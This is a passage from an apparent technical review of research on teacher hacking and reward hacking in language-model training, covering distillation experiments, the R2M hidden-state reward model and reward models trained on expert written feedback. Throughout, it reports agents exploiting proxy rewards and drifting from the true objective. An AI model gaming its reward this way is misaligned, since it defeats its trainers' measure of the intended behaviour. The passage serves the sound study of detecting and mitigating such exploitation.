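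The experiments used a chain of three models. A 3-billion-parameter model, the oracle, stood for the ideal behaviour. A teacher learned from a limited number of the oracle's answers, and a student then learned from the teacher. The KL divergence between student and oracle was the true measure of how far the student was from the ideal behaviour, and the divergence between student and teacher was the proxy. In the main experiment, an 800-million-parameter teacher trained a 250-million-parameter student to summarise news articles.

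When the student trained for 50 epochs on a fixed set of the teacher's answers, it kept getting closer to the teacher but eventually moved away from the oracle. This did not happen when the teacher or the student wrote new answers for every batch, or when the student trained on the fixed set for only one to three epochs. For a fixed total number of answers, using fewer prompts with more answers to each made the problem worse. Enlarging the dataset by collecting two or three answers to every prompt made it milder.

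The researchers also found a warning sign that requires no oracle. With fresh data, the distance D to the teacher followed a power law in training time t:

$$D(t) \approx a\,t^{-b} \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \log D(t) \approx \log a - b \log t$$

This is a straight line when both axes are logarithmic. With the fixed dataset, the curve left the line around the time teacher hacking began. Suppose the distance is 8 after 1 epoch, 4 after 4 epochs and 2 after 16. If it stayed on the line, it would be 1 after 64 epochs, so a measured distance of 1.6 would be a reason to check the student against a better judge. It wouldn't prove teacher hacking, because a departure from the line could have other causes, such as a learning rate that is too low.

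Fresh data does not always protect an agent. In the on-policy distillation run that ended in endless repetition, the student collapsed even though it wrote new answers for every batch. One difference is that Tiapkin and colleagues first trained their students on the oracle's answers, much like the supervised warm-up that prevented the collapse in the other work. Their models were also small and used an encoder-decoder design, which most current language models do not.

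### Giving the reward model the agent's hidden states

Retraining the whole reward model at every step would take too much compute. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) introduced R2M, a method that updates only a small part of the reward model and needs no new labels. The reward model's input is normally only the text. R2M adds the agent's hidden states, the numbers that the agent's last layer computes for each token. The researchers had found that hidden states were more alike for two answers with the same preference label than for two with different labels.

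An added attention layer picks out relevant information from the agent's hidden states and combines it with the reward model's own summary of the text. The agent's states get little weight at first and more as training continues. After each update of the agent, the program takes the highest- and lowest-scoring answers to each prompt and trains the attention and scoring layers to score the first above the second. A second term in the loss widens the differences between scores within a group of answers, so that the reward still varies when the agent's answers become similar.

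The table gives each agent's win rate, the percentage of comparisons in which a judge preferred its answer to a reference answer. All the agents used the training algorithm RLOO, which, like GRPO, compares answers within a group.

| Reward | Conversation, 8B agent | Summaries, 2.8B agent |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 22.6 | 42.3 |
| Frozen reward model | 30.2 | 75.3 |
| Scoring layer retrained on its own rankings | 31.8 | 66.9 |
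| R2M | 38.2 | 81.6 |

Retraining the scoring layer without the hidden states barely helped in conversation and made summarisation worse, so the gains seem to depend on the information in those states. When the researchers replaced the hidden states with random noise, the conversation agent's win rate fell to 26.4. On a separate test set of comparisons, the reward model's accuracy was 72.3% in its original form, 69.2% with the untrained attention layer and 78.6% after the run.

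R2M updates the reward model without any outside judgement, so if the model already gives an exploit the highest score in a group, the update reinforces that ranking. The agents also moved further from their starting points than they did with a frozen reward model. They were better after runs of a fixed length, but the published comparisons do not show a full rise and fall of the true reward, so it is unclear how much longer training could safely continue. The reward model in the conversation experiments had 8 billion parameters, at least as many as the agents.

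### Learning from an expert's written feedback

A written assessment gives the reward model the reasons one answer is better than another, which a comparison leaves out. Ye and Benton used this extra information in two tasks whose outputs no program can check. Qwen3-8B wrote short stories, and Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote plans for experiments in AI alignment research. A stronger language model played the expert, writing a detailed assessment of each output and then scoring it. A copy of the agent's original model supplied the reward.

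The researchers measured each method's success by the share of a performance gap it recovered. The gap is the difference between the agent before training and an agent trained directly on the expert's scores. Training directly on the expert's scores takes on the order of 100,000 assessments. For the stories, the gap was 39 points, so recovering 80% of it means a gain of about 31 points.

| Source of the reward | Stories | Research plans |
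|---|---|---|
| Copy of the agent with the expert's grading instructions | 8% | 39% |
| The same, with rubrics revised from the expert's feedback | up to 35%, with 50 times fewer assessments | about 35%, with 30 times fewer |
| Copy fine-tuned on the expert's assessments | about 80%, with up to 20 times fewer; 100%, with 3 times fewer | 100%, with 10 times fewer |

To revise the rubric, the expert model compared its assessments with the copy's and wrote new grading instructions. One revision helped with the stories, but later ones added little. After the agent had trained against one rubric, changes to the instructions could no longer correct the copy's judgement well enough. For the research plans, the revised rubrics did no better than the original instructions.

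Fine-tuning worked better because it changed the reward network's weights. Every few hundred steps, the expert assessed the agent's latest outputs, and the reward network learned to reproduce the assessments. A reward network trained only on the expert's numerical scores, with the same amount of data as the largest version, was much easier to exploit, and the expert's score began to fall within 200 steps of every update. A reward network trained only on the expert's comments did as well as one trained on both comments and scores. A human expert could therefore leave out the scores, which people often find hard to give consistently.

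Ye and Benton tried assessing the outputs on which the reward network's grades varied most, and those on which it disagreed most with the expert. Neither method produced a measurably better rubric than assessing a random sample.

Each method was tested in only one or two runs, and the expert was a language model whose assessments are probably more consistent than those of several people. The number of assessments is also still large. The smallest fine-tuning setup needed 3,000 before training and 1,500 more at every update. At ten minutes each, a human expert would need 500 hours for the first 3,000.
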